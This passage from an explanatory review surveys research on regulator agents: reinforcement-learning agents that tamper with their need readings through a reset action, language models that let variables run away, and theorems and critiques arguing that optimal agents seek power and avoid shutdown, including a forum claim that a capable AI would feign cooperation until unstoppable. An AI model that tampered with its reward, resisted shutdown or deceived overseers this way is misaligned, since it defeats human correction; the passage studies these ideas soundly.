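Solving the puzzle earns more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found routes that reset the needs once or twice, solved the puzzle and earned a total reward of at least 1.46. An ideal agent would therefore use the reset briefly and then solve the puzzle, but the trained agents almost never solved it. The table shows how many training runs out of 20 produced an agent that reliably solved the puzzle. Normalization means that the learning algorithm, PPO, rescales its estimates of how good each action was within each small batch of experience.

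| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 |

The needs helped only when the agent couldn't reset them. With normalization on, DoorKey agents that had only the puzzle's own reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had slowly growing needs succeeded in all 20. When agents could reset their needs, they succeeded in 1 run, fewer than agents with no needs.

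These agents chose actions almost at random. They used the reset button on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among the seven actions at random. The DoorKey agents got hold of the key in most episodes (73–92%) but seldom opened the door (14–17%). Their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from the needs. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

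The proposed explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all of the available relief. These frequent small rewards then overwhelm the rare reward for solving the puzzle. Metoyer did not test this explanation. All the experiments also used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings, including the one that encourages random behavior. That setting may matter a lot here, because the failure consists of acting almost at random.

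Penalizing the agent for each reset solved the problem. In DoorKey, a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1, and this was one of the 9 registered hypotheses, out of 23, that the results did not support. The penalty is easy to apply in a grid puzzle, but the designer has to know which action is the tampering one, and that would probably be the hard part in a more complicated world.

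Some agents without the reset instead learned to drop the key and pick it up again, which relieved the need to pick things up. In DoorKey with normalization on, none did this when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The strategy worked poorly. Among agents whose needs grew even faster, the repeated pick-ups kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the agent lost between 1.3 and 1.5 points per episode to its needs. In KeyCorridor, agents learned this habit early in training, and nearly all had stopped by the end.

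Whether the reset counts as regulation or tampering depends on what the needs represent. In these simulations they are only numbers that don't track the state of a body, so the reset does bring them to the set point. In an animal, the equivalent would be a drug that removes hunger without supplying food, and the animal would eventually starve. Metoyer classes the reset as tampering with the input to the reward function, since the function itself stays the same.

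In its effect on the agent's control of its surroundings, the reset worked more like a hiding place. It steadied the agent's internal variables without changing anything outside. An agent that could reset from anywhere had little to gain from opening the door, and usually left it shut.

### Language models told to hold a variable steady

A developer can also describe a set point in words and ask a language model to maintain it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (*BioBlue*, 2025) gave this kind of task to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in 10 runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read the current values and a reward score in text and replied with how much to consume. Random changes pushed the values up or down. The model could consume more when a value was too low, but could only wait when it was too high.

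Both models did well with one variable and rarely failed. With two independent variables, each with a target of 100, both models repeatedly let one variable run far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables within about 10 units of their targets until step 41. It then kept consuming to raise the second variable, which was already too high, and by step 96 that variable was 232 units above target. In another run, the model raised its consumption by 5 units at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and the variable ended nearly 11,000 units too high.

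Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples of these failures and the raw logs, but no failure rates. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the runs would be misleading because the failures begin at different steps and, since either variable can run away, an average would make the two look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but it would still be possible to count the failed runs. They report only that some runs succeeded to the end and that a model usually didn't recover once it started to fail.

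Two other tasks had no set point. In one, the model could collect up to 10 units per step, split between two goods, and each additional unit of a good was worth less. Dividing the units evenly is the sensible choice, but Claude 3.5 Haiku collected only the first good for the last 90 steps of one run. A hint about balancing helped, though GPT-4o mini still abandoned one good in a run with the hint. In the other task, the model harvested a resource that regrows. Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

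Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes without testing them. The models may copy their own recent answers instead of following the instructions, or they may fall back on maximizing because training usually rewards more of everything. They may also have learned to add up separate goals, so that doing well enough on one makes up for neglecting another. The run that ended at 325 looks most like copying, because the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 is an easy pattern to continue.

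These results are about how well models follow an instruction. The models only read the reward score and were not trained on it, so they had no drive in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, and the task gave them no reading to tamper with. They just failed to keep the variables near their set points. The models are also much less capable than current ones, which may not make the same mistakes.

Pihlakas has also built tests for agents that move around a grid. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* introduces eight environments meant to bring out similar mistakes, including maximizing a variable that should stay within a range and using up a resource that others share. Pihlakas and colleagues describe their motivation as the idea that bounded goals should give an agent less reason to do anything extreme.

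### Changing the surroundings

Animals often keep themselves steady by changing their surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of earthworms, which alter the structure and chemistry of the soil around them and so live in very different conditions from those in soil without worms. Honeybees regulate their nest around a measured set point, keeping the part where their young develop at roughly 32 to 36°C. They warm it by shivering their flight muscles and cool it by fanning their wings and evaporating water. The temperature they regulate is internal to the colony but external to each bee.

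Bruineberg and colleagues simulated a simpler case, the shortcuts that people wear into the grass of a park. Their agent moves on a grid of 8 by 8 squares and expects to reach a goal without stepping on closed squares. It can see only whether its current square is open or closed. Each visit makes a square more likely to be open the next time, just as walking on long grass makes it easier to walk on. The agent doesn't know that its steps have this effect.

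The agent's beliefs and the ground change by the same learning rule, based on counts of what has happened at each square. A large starting count slows the change in both. Suppose a closed square starts with a count of 1 for "closed" and 0 for "open". After three visits, the counts are 1 and 3, so the square is open three quarters of the time. If the "closed" count starts at 16 instead, the square is open only 3 times in 19 after three visits, or about 16% of the time.

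| Agent | Ground | Result after four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Learns fast | Changes slowly | Follows the existing open path |
| Learns fast | Changes fast | Follows the existing path and doesn't notice the shortcut it has opened |
| Learns slowly | Changes slowly | Finds no open path |
| Learns slowly | Changes fast | Wears a new path straight toward the goal |

The agent that was slowest to accept that its route was closed changed its world most directly, because it kept walking the same route until the route opened. The fast learner gave up on the closed squares after one visit, so it never went back to find that they had changed. The slow learner controlled its surroundings without planning to, because its expectation was firm and the ground was soft.

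Changing the surroundings did not always make them more predictable. Over 32 trials, the fast learner on ground that hardly changed had the lowest free energy. On ground that changed quickly, the fast learner still expected mild surprise, because it kept altering the world it was trying to predict. Bruineberg and colleagues did not let the agent know about its effect on the ground, because they wanted to see whether paths would appear without planning. With that knowledge, the agent could have planned a path and then made it.

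The ground in this simulation has no goals of its own. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that something similar would happen if an agent's environment consisted of other agents, though they did not simulate this case. A stubborn agent, one that hardly revises its expectations, would keep behaving as before, and more flexible agents would have to adapt to it. If this is right, an agent could come to dominate others just by learning more slowly.

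## Whether a regulator acquires a general drive for control

The agents in these experiments took control of particular things, such as a door, a butterfly or a bouncing box. A much broader claim is that any system that keeps something steady has a reason to extend its control over its surroundings. The argument for this claim starts with an agent that has nothing left to correct.

### The incentive at the set point

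Suppose an agent is at its set point, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a disturbance will move it away. The probability of at least one disturbance in the next 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If the agent takes control of the source and lowers the chance to 0.1% per step, the probability falls to about 0.10. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead therefore has a reason to take control while it is still at its set point.

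The same argument then applies again. Another tenfold cut lowers the probability to 0.01, and one more lowers it to 0.001. But the three cuts lower the probability by 0.54, 0.09 and 0.009, so even a small penalty for acting will soon outweigh the gain. A modest aim therefore need not turn into an unlimited one, even though there is always something left to gain.

Suppose each disturbance pushes the variable 10 units off target for one step, and each cut in the disturbance rate carries a penalty equal to 3 units of deviation. The first cut prevents an average of 0.009 disturbances per step, or 0.09 units of deviation. Over 100 steps that adds up to 9 units, so the agent makes the cut. The second cut would prevent only 0.9 units over the same period, so the agent stops there. An agent that looks only 20 steps ahead doesn't make even the first cut, because it would prevent just 1.8 units. If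 the agent looks ahead indefinitely with a discount factor γ, the first cut is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.97.

Whether an agent seeks control also depends on the form of its reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for each fall in its drive, so an agent knocked 10 units off target loses 10 and then gains 10γ when it recovers. With γ = 0.99, its net loss from each disturbance is only 0.1, and it gains 0.09 in total from the first cut. An agent penalized for its deviation at every step would gain 9 from the same cut. The two rewards rank policies identically when actions carry no penalty, but the same action penalty can stop the homeostatic agent from seeking control without stopping the other.

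A "good enough" rule can also remove the incentive, if it sets an acceptable level of risk. A thermostat that accepts anything between 19.5 and 20.5°C ignores small disturbances, but an agent that maximizes its chance of staying in that band still gains by making large ones rarer. If the agent instead needs only a 90% chance of staying on target for the next 10 steps, it can leave the source alone, because it already has a 90.4% chance without controlling anything. If it needed 95%, it would have to lower the risk to about 0.5% per step, but would have no reason to lower it further. It would be hard to train an agent to follow this rule, because a single run shows whether a disturbance came but not how likely it was.

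The argument also assumes that the agent has no better way to deal with disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe two ways in which a cow regulates its blood temperature. A center in its brain increases heat production after the blood has cooled. The cow also senses cold air at its skin and produces more heat before its blood cools. A regulator that reacts to errors always leaves some variation, while one that reacts to their causes can in principle leave none. With early enough warning and enough heat, the cow would gain nothing by controlling the wind. An agent that can reset its own reading, like those in Metoyer's puzzles, can correct it without any warning.

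### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby found a limit on how much any regulator can achieve with the actions it has. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of distinguishable possibilities, measured here in bits. D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's actions and E the outcomes in the variables that matter. K is buffering, the variety that passive features absorb, such as insulation in a house.

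For example, a dial with 16 positions starts at 0. A disturbance turns it by a random amount from 0 to 15 positions, which is 4 bits of variety. The regulator can see the dial and turn it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 positions, which is 2 bits. The best it can do is leave the dial somewhere from 0 to 3, so the outcome still has 2 bits of variety. The table shows three ways to reduce that variety.

| Setup | Disturbances | Actions | Buffering | Least variety left |
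|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four possible corrections | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sixteen possible corrections | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Notches that stop the dial only at even positions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Source controlled, so only turns of 0, 4, 8 or 12 occur | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One bit of extra capability therefore counts the same in the law as one bit of insulation or one bit of control over the source. The law gives only a lower bound, though, which a regulator may not be able to reach. If controlling the source left turns of 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead, the disturbances would still have 2 bits, but the regulator's four corrections could not cancel them.

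The law gives a regulator some reason to acquire more capability. Principia Cybernetica recommends always trying to maximize internal variety, because the variety of possible disturbances is unlimited. But for any particular set of disturbances, extra variety eventually stops helping. The regulator of the dial, for example, would gain nothing from a seventeenth correction. The same page describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment. The strong version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, is false in general because it leaves out buffering.

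### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem concerns a regulator's knowledge, whereas requisite variety concerns its capability. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of outcomes, which is very close to the aim of a surprise-minimizing agent. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this always takes the same action in a given state of the system. The regulator is a "model" of the system in the sense that its actions are a function of the system's states.

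The proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, X and Y. If X has an overall probability of 0.6 and Y 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator then chooses the response that leads to X a little more often, the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits. This contradicts the assumption that the original regulator was optimal. So all the responses that an optimal regulator makes to one state must lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without raising the entropy.

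Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem allows other regulators that are just as successful but needlessly complicated. Their paper's title overstates this result, which Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider a failure even on the theorem's own terms in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also reports criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". The definition of a model is so loose that even a regulator that responds to every state with the same action qualifies.

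Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An outside observer can then describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from what it senses. This holds whether the agent regulates a room or its own body. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door shut without sensing anything, so the observer can describe it as having a single vague belief that never changes.

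This weakens the support that the good regulator theorem gives to Friston's claim, in the dark room dialogue, that every agent embodies a model of its world. A creature might count as embodying a model under either theorem without expecting anything as specific as daylight.

Neither theorem shows that a regulator will seek more knowledge, because both describe regulators that already work. Better information can still help, as signals from the cow's skin do. Conant and Ashby note that if the system slowly changes, the regulator's model has to change with it. This is a reason to keep learning about the system, but not about everything.

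Conant and Ashby's proof also holds the probabilities of the system's states fixed and lets the regulator choose only its responses. A regulator that shut the window or shot the attackers would change those probabilities. Because the proof rules out such actions, it can't show whether a regulator would try to control the sources of its disturbances.

### The theorems on power-seeking

A more direct argument holds that agents with very different goals will all find power useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such widely useful aims convergent instrumental values. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a version of this idea into theorems. They define the power of a state s as

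Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns a sum over time into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Having more states to choose from raises the power further.

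The main results come from a symmetry argument. Suppose a patient agent has to choose between shutdown and a room with two states, A and B, and can stay forever in any of the three. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and A or B has it in the other four. If the room had ten states and every state had a different reward, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one arrangement in eleven. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for worlds with the right symmetries. They conclude that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open, and that an agent maximizing its average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

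The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random, and that nobody formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

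### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's refinement

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) denies that these results support the conclusion usually drawn from them. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad cares about other things too. Arguments for catastrophe also need the further claim that an agent that pursues some power will pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity.

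Thorstad first objects to the kind of power the theorems measure. An agent has power in this sense if it can achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that keeps its options open in order to save the whales also counts as power-seeking. Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown doesn't amount to disempowering anyone. Disempowering humans might even close off options, according to an argument Thorstad cites from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

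Another objection uses an imaginary world called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states, which the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states and the room in the earlier example still had two, ten arrangements in twelve would favor Dreamland. If the theorems predict behavior, designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would treat all those states as one dull state, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

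Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the actual agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but upbringing and moral learning make that swap unlikely. Training might do the same for an artificial agent. This objection seems the strongest of the three, though it depends on training reliably instilling the intended values. Turner and colleagues are more cautious, writing that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

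The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses decision trees, which represent sequences of choices and chance events, and doesn't assume that rewards add up over time. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

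However, many options can't be compared in this way, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The proof compares two options when there are four possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

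| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent is easy to please and chooses protection against the bad outcome, while the second is hard to please and chooses a better chance of the good one. A regulator with a wide tolerance band resembles the first agent, so the most valuable power for it is the ability to prevent a few disasters. A regulator that must hold a variable at one exact value is more like the second. "Seeking power" could therefore mean different things even for two thermostats with different tolerances.

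Tarsney thinks the idea that agents tend to seek power predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent's goals. In a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power takes resources and is risky, the idea may predict rather little.

One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any toppings by asking, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. So whether robots would disable one another, as Rhinehart and colleagues warn, depends on their aims and on whether they can settle on a convention like keeping right in a corridor.

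### Whether surprise minimizers fit the theorems

Turner and colleagues assume that each state has a fixed reward, but a SMiRL agent's reward for a state depends on the states it has already visited. The assumption holds if the state includes the agent's model and the step number, since each combination then has a fixed reward. Berseth and colleagues gave the policy both as inputs.

But this repair makes the theorems less useful. The results about shutdown compare places where an agent can stay forever, but the step number always rises, so the agent never sees the same combination twice and can't settle anywhere until the episode ends. The symmetry argument also relies on counting rearrangements of the rewards, and most rearrangements of a surprise reward have nothing to do with surprise. One might reward the agent for seeing blue after ten views of red. We can therefore infer little about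 the reward that penalizes surprise from a result about most rearrangements.

Calculating the surprise directly shows that whether an agent avoids shutdown depends on how training scores it. Suppose training continues to score the agent after shutdown, when it sees only a blank screen. If the reward depends on what the agent sees, shutdown removes all surprise, as a dark room would, and an agent in a noisy world would seek it out. If the reward depends on the state of the world, the jumping object still adds 2 bits of surprise per step after shutdown, so the agent does better to stay on and stop the object. If scoring instead ends at shutdown, the result depends on whether ordinary steps earn positive or negative rewards, as it did for the Tetris agent that could gain by losing quickly.

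A homeostatic agent fits the theorems more easily, because its internal variables can be part of the state and its set points don't change. But once the reward is known, averaging over possible rewards is unnecessary, and the set-point calculation applies directly. Its result depends on the costs, the horizon and the size of the disturbances. The calculation gives only the best policy, which a trained agent may not learn. The agents that Rhinehart and colleagues trained for niche creation controlled less than a random policy did, even though their reward favored control in theory.

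### Free energy and power

Some writers on AI-safety forums have tried to connect surprise minimization and power-seeking more directly. *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* uses a chess game between Alice and Bob as its main example. Alice controls her own moves, and Bob's moves make the game unpredictable for her. The post equates power with being able to predict how the game will develop, so Alice gains power by reducing the influence of Bob's moves. On this view, an agent would generally gain power by reducing the free energy of its environment, and power-seeking would not arise in a system without uncertainty.

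The argument has several problems. If Alice could read Bob's mind, she could predict all his moves without choosing any of them. That would help her win, but knowing a train's timetable gives someone no more control over the train. Turner and colleagues' results also hold when the agent faces no uncertainty. In the three-state example, the agent knows where each choice leads and what each state is worth, and most arrangements of the rewards still favor staying on.

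The post also assumes that the agent's influence and the environment's add up to a fixed total. The tagging example is a counterexample, because freezing a particle took away its ability to move and also lowered the agent's empowerment.

The argument works better when an opponent's freedom threatens exactly what the agent prefers, as in chess. A commenter objected that repeated, mutually beneficial dealings favor honesty and cooperation, and that an agent's need for energy to maintain itself limits how far it can expand. The poster replied that a very capable AI would be in a situation more like chess, competing for limited resources and pretending to cooperate until nobody could stop it. Whether the theory predicts domination therefore depends on the agents' preferences and resources as well as on free energy.

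A related argument is that gaining capability seems to be part of the objective itself, because an agent that minimizes expected free energy over a long future can usually lower it by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. For the animal in the den, though, this was true only on the first day. Once it knew the weather and the bush, staying in was the better choice, and better planning would not have changed that. Better planning would be valuable if the den might flood, but that case falls under the set-point argument.

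Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to compare how much agency different active-inference agents have in a T-shaped maze. They argue that exploring increases empowerment, which makes more exploring possible. They conclude that as agents explore to resolve ambiguity, the effective way to control them will shift from imposing outside constraints to adjusting their preferences. If that is right, designers worried about control should look first at the agent's preferred distribution.

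### Control as a means or an end

So far, control has been valuable only because it lowers surprise or deviation. An agent might also come to pursue control for its own sake, even where control made its world less predictable. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. If freezing things lowered surprise in every training world, a policy that freezes whatever moves would have earned the same reward as one that freezes only what will cause surprise.

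Thorstad reports a known case of this kind, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value keys. In a world with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that more capable systems, trained on far more varied data, are unlikely to make this mistake. When asked about the strategy, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, answered that collecting keys without opening chests would be counterproductive. This is weak evidence, because an agent can explain why a strategy is a mistake and still follow it. The argument from varied training is stronger, and it suggests also training surprise minimizers in worlds where control backfires.

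One test could be to train an agent to freeze objects that jump at random among four cells by tagging them, then put it in a world where an object moves back and forth between two cells and tagging it makes it jump among all four. If surprise is measured by how often the object visits each cell, regardless of order, the untouched object adds about 1 bit per step and the tagged one about 2. If it is measured by next-step prediction, the untouched object adds almost nothing after the first sighting. Leaving the object alone produces less surprise under either measure, so an agent that controls things only to keep them predictable should stop tagging once it learns the effect.

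An agent that has never seen a tag backfire will try one, so only later tags would be evidence of a drive for control. A policy whose weights no longer change might also keep tagging out of habit rather than because it values control. The most informative subject would be an agent that plans with a model of its world and has had time to learn how tagging works in the new world. If it tagged even though its model predicted that tagging would increase surprise, control would have become a goal in its own right. Researchers could also let an ordinary agent keep training on the original reward and measure how long the tagging lasts.

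Kaiser and Hamann ran a similar test when they moved swarm controllers from a crowded grid to sparser ones. Some robots kept grouping although other behavior would have scored better. The robots' networks couldn't learn during a trial, so this shows that a habit can persist after it stops being useful, but not that the robots valued grouping. Hugessen and colleagues trained separate agents for the maze and the butterfly field, so their results don't show what an agent trained to hunt butterflies would do where hunting made the world less orderly.

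Predictability can also be a means of earning reward. A familiar claim about recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, is that they make their users more predictable. Such systems usually earn reward for clicks or viewing time, and Thorstad mentions watch time as an example of a crude objective. Suppose there are four kinds of video and a user is equally likely to want any of them, so the best guess succeeds 25% of the time. If recommendations narrowed the user's taste until one kind was right 70% of the time, clicks would rise. The system therefore has an incentive to narrow tastes, but this doesn't show that existing systems do so. A rising click rate is poor evidence, because the system may only have learned more about tastes that haven't changed. A better test would compare how varied people's choices become with and without the recommendations. Predictability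 isn't enough to earn reward, since a user who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable.
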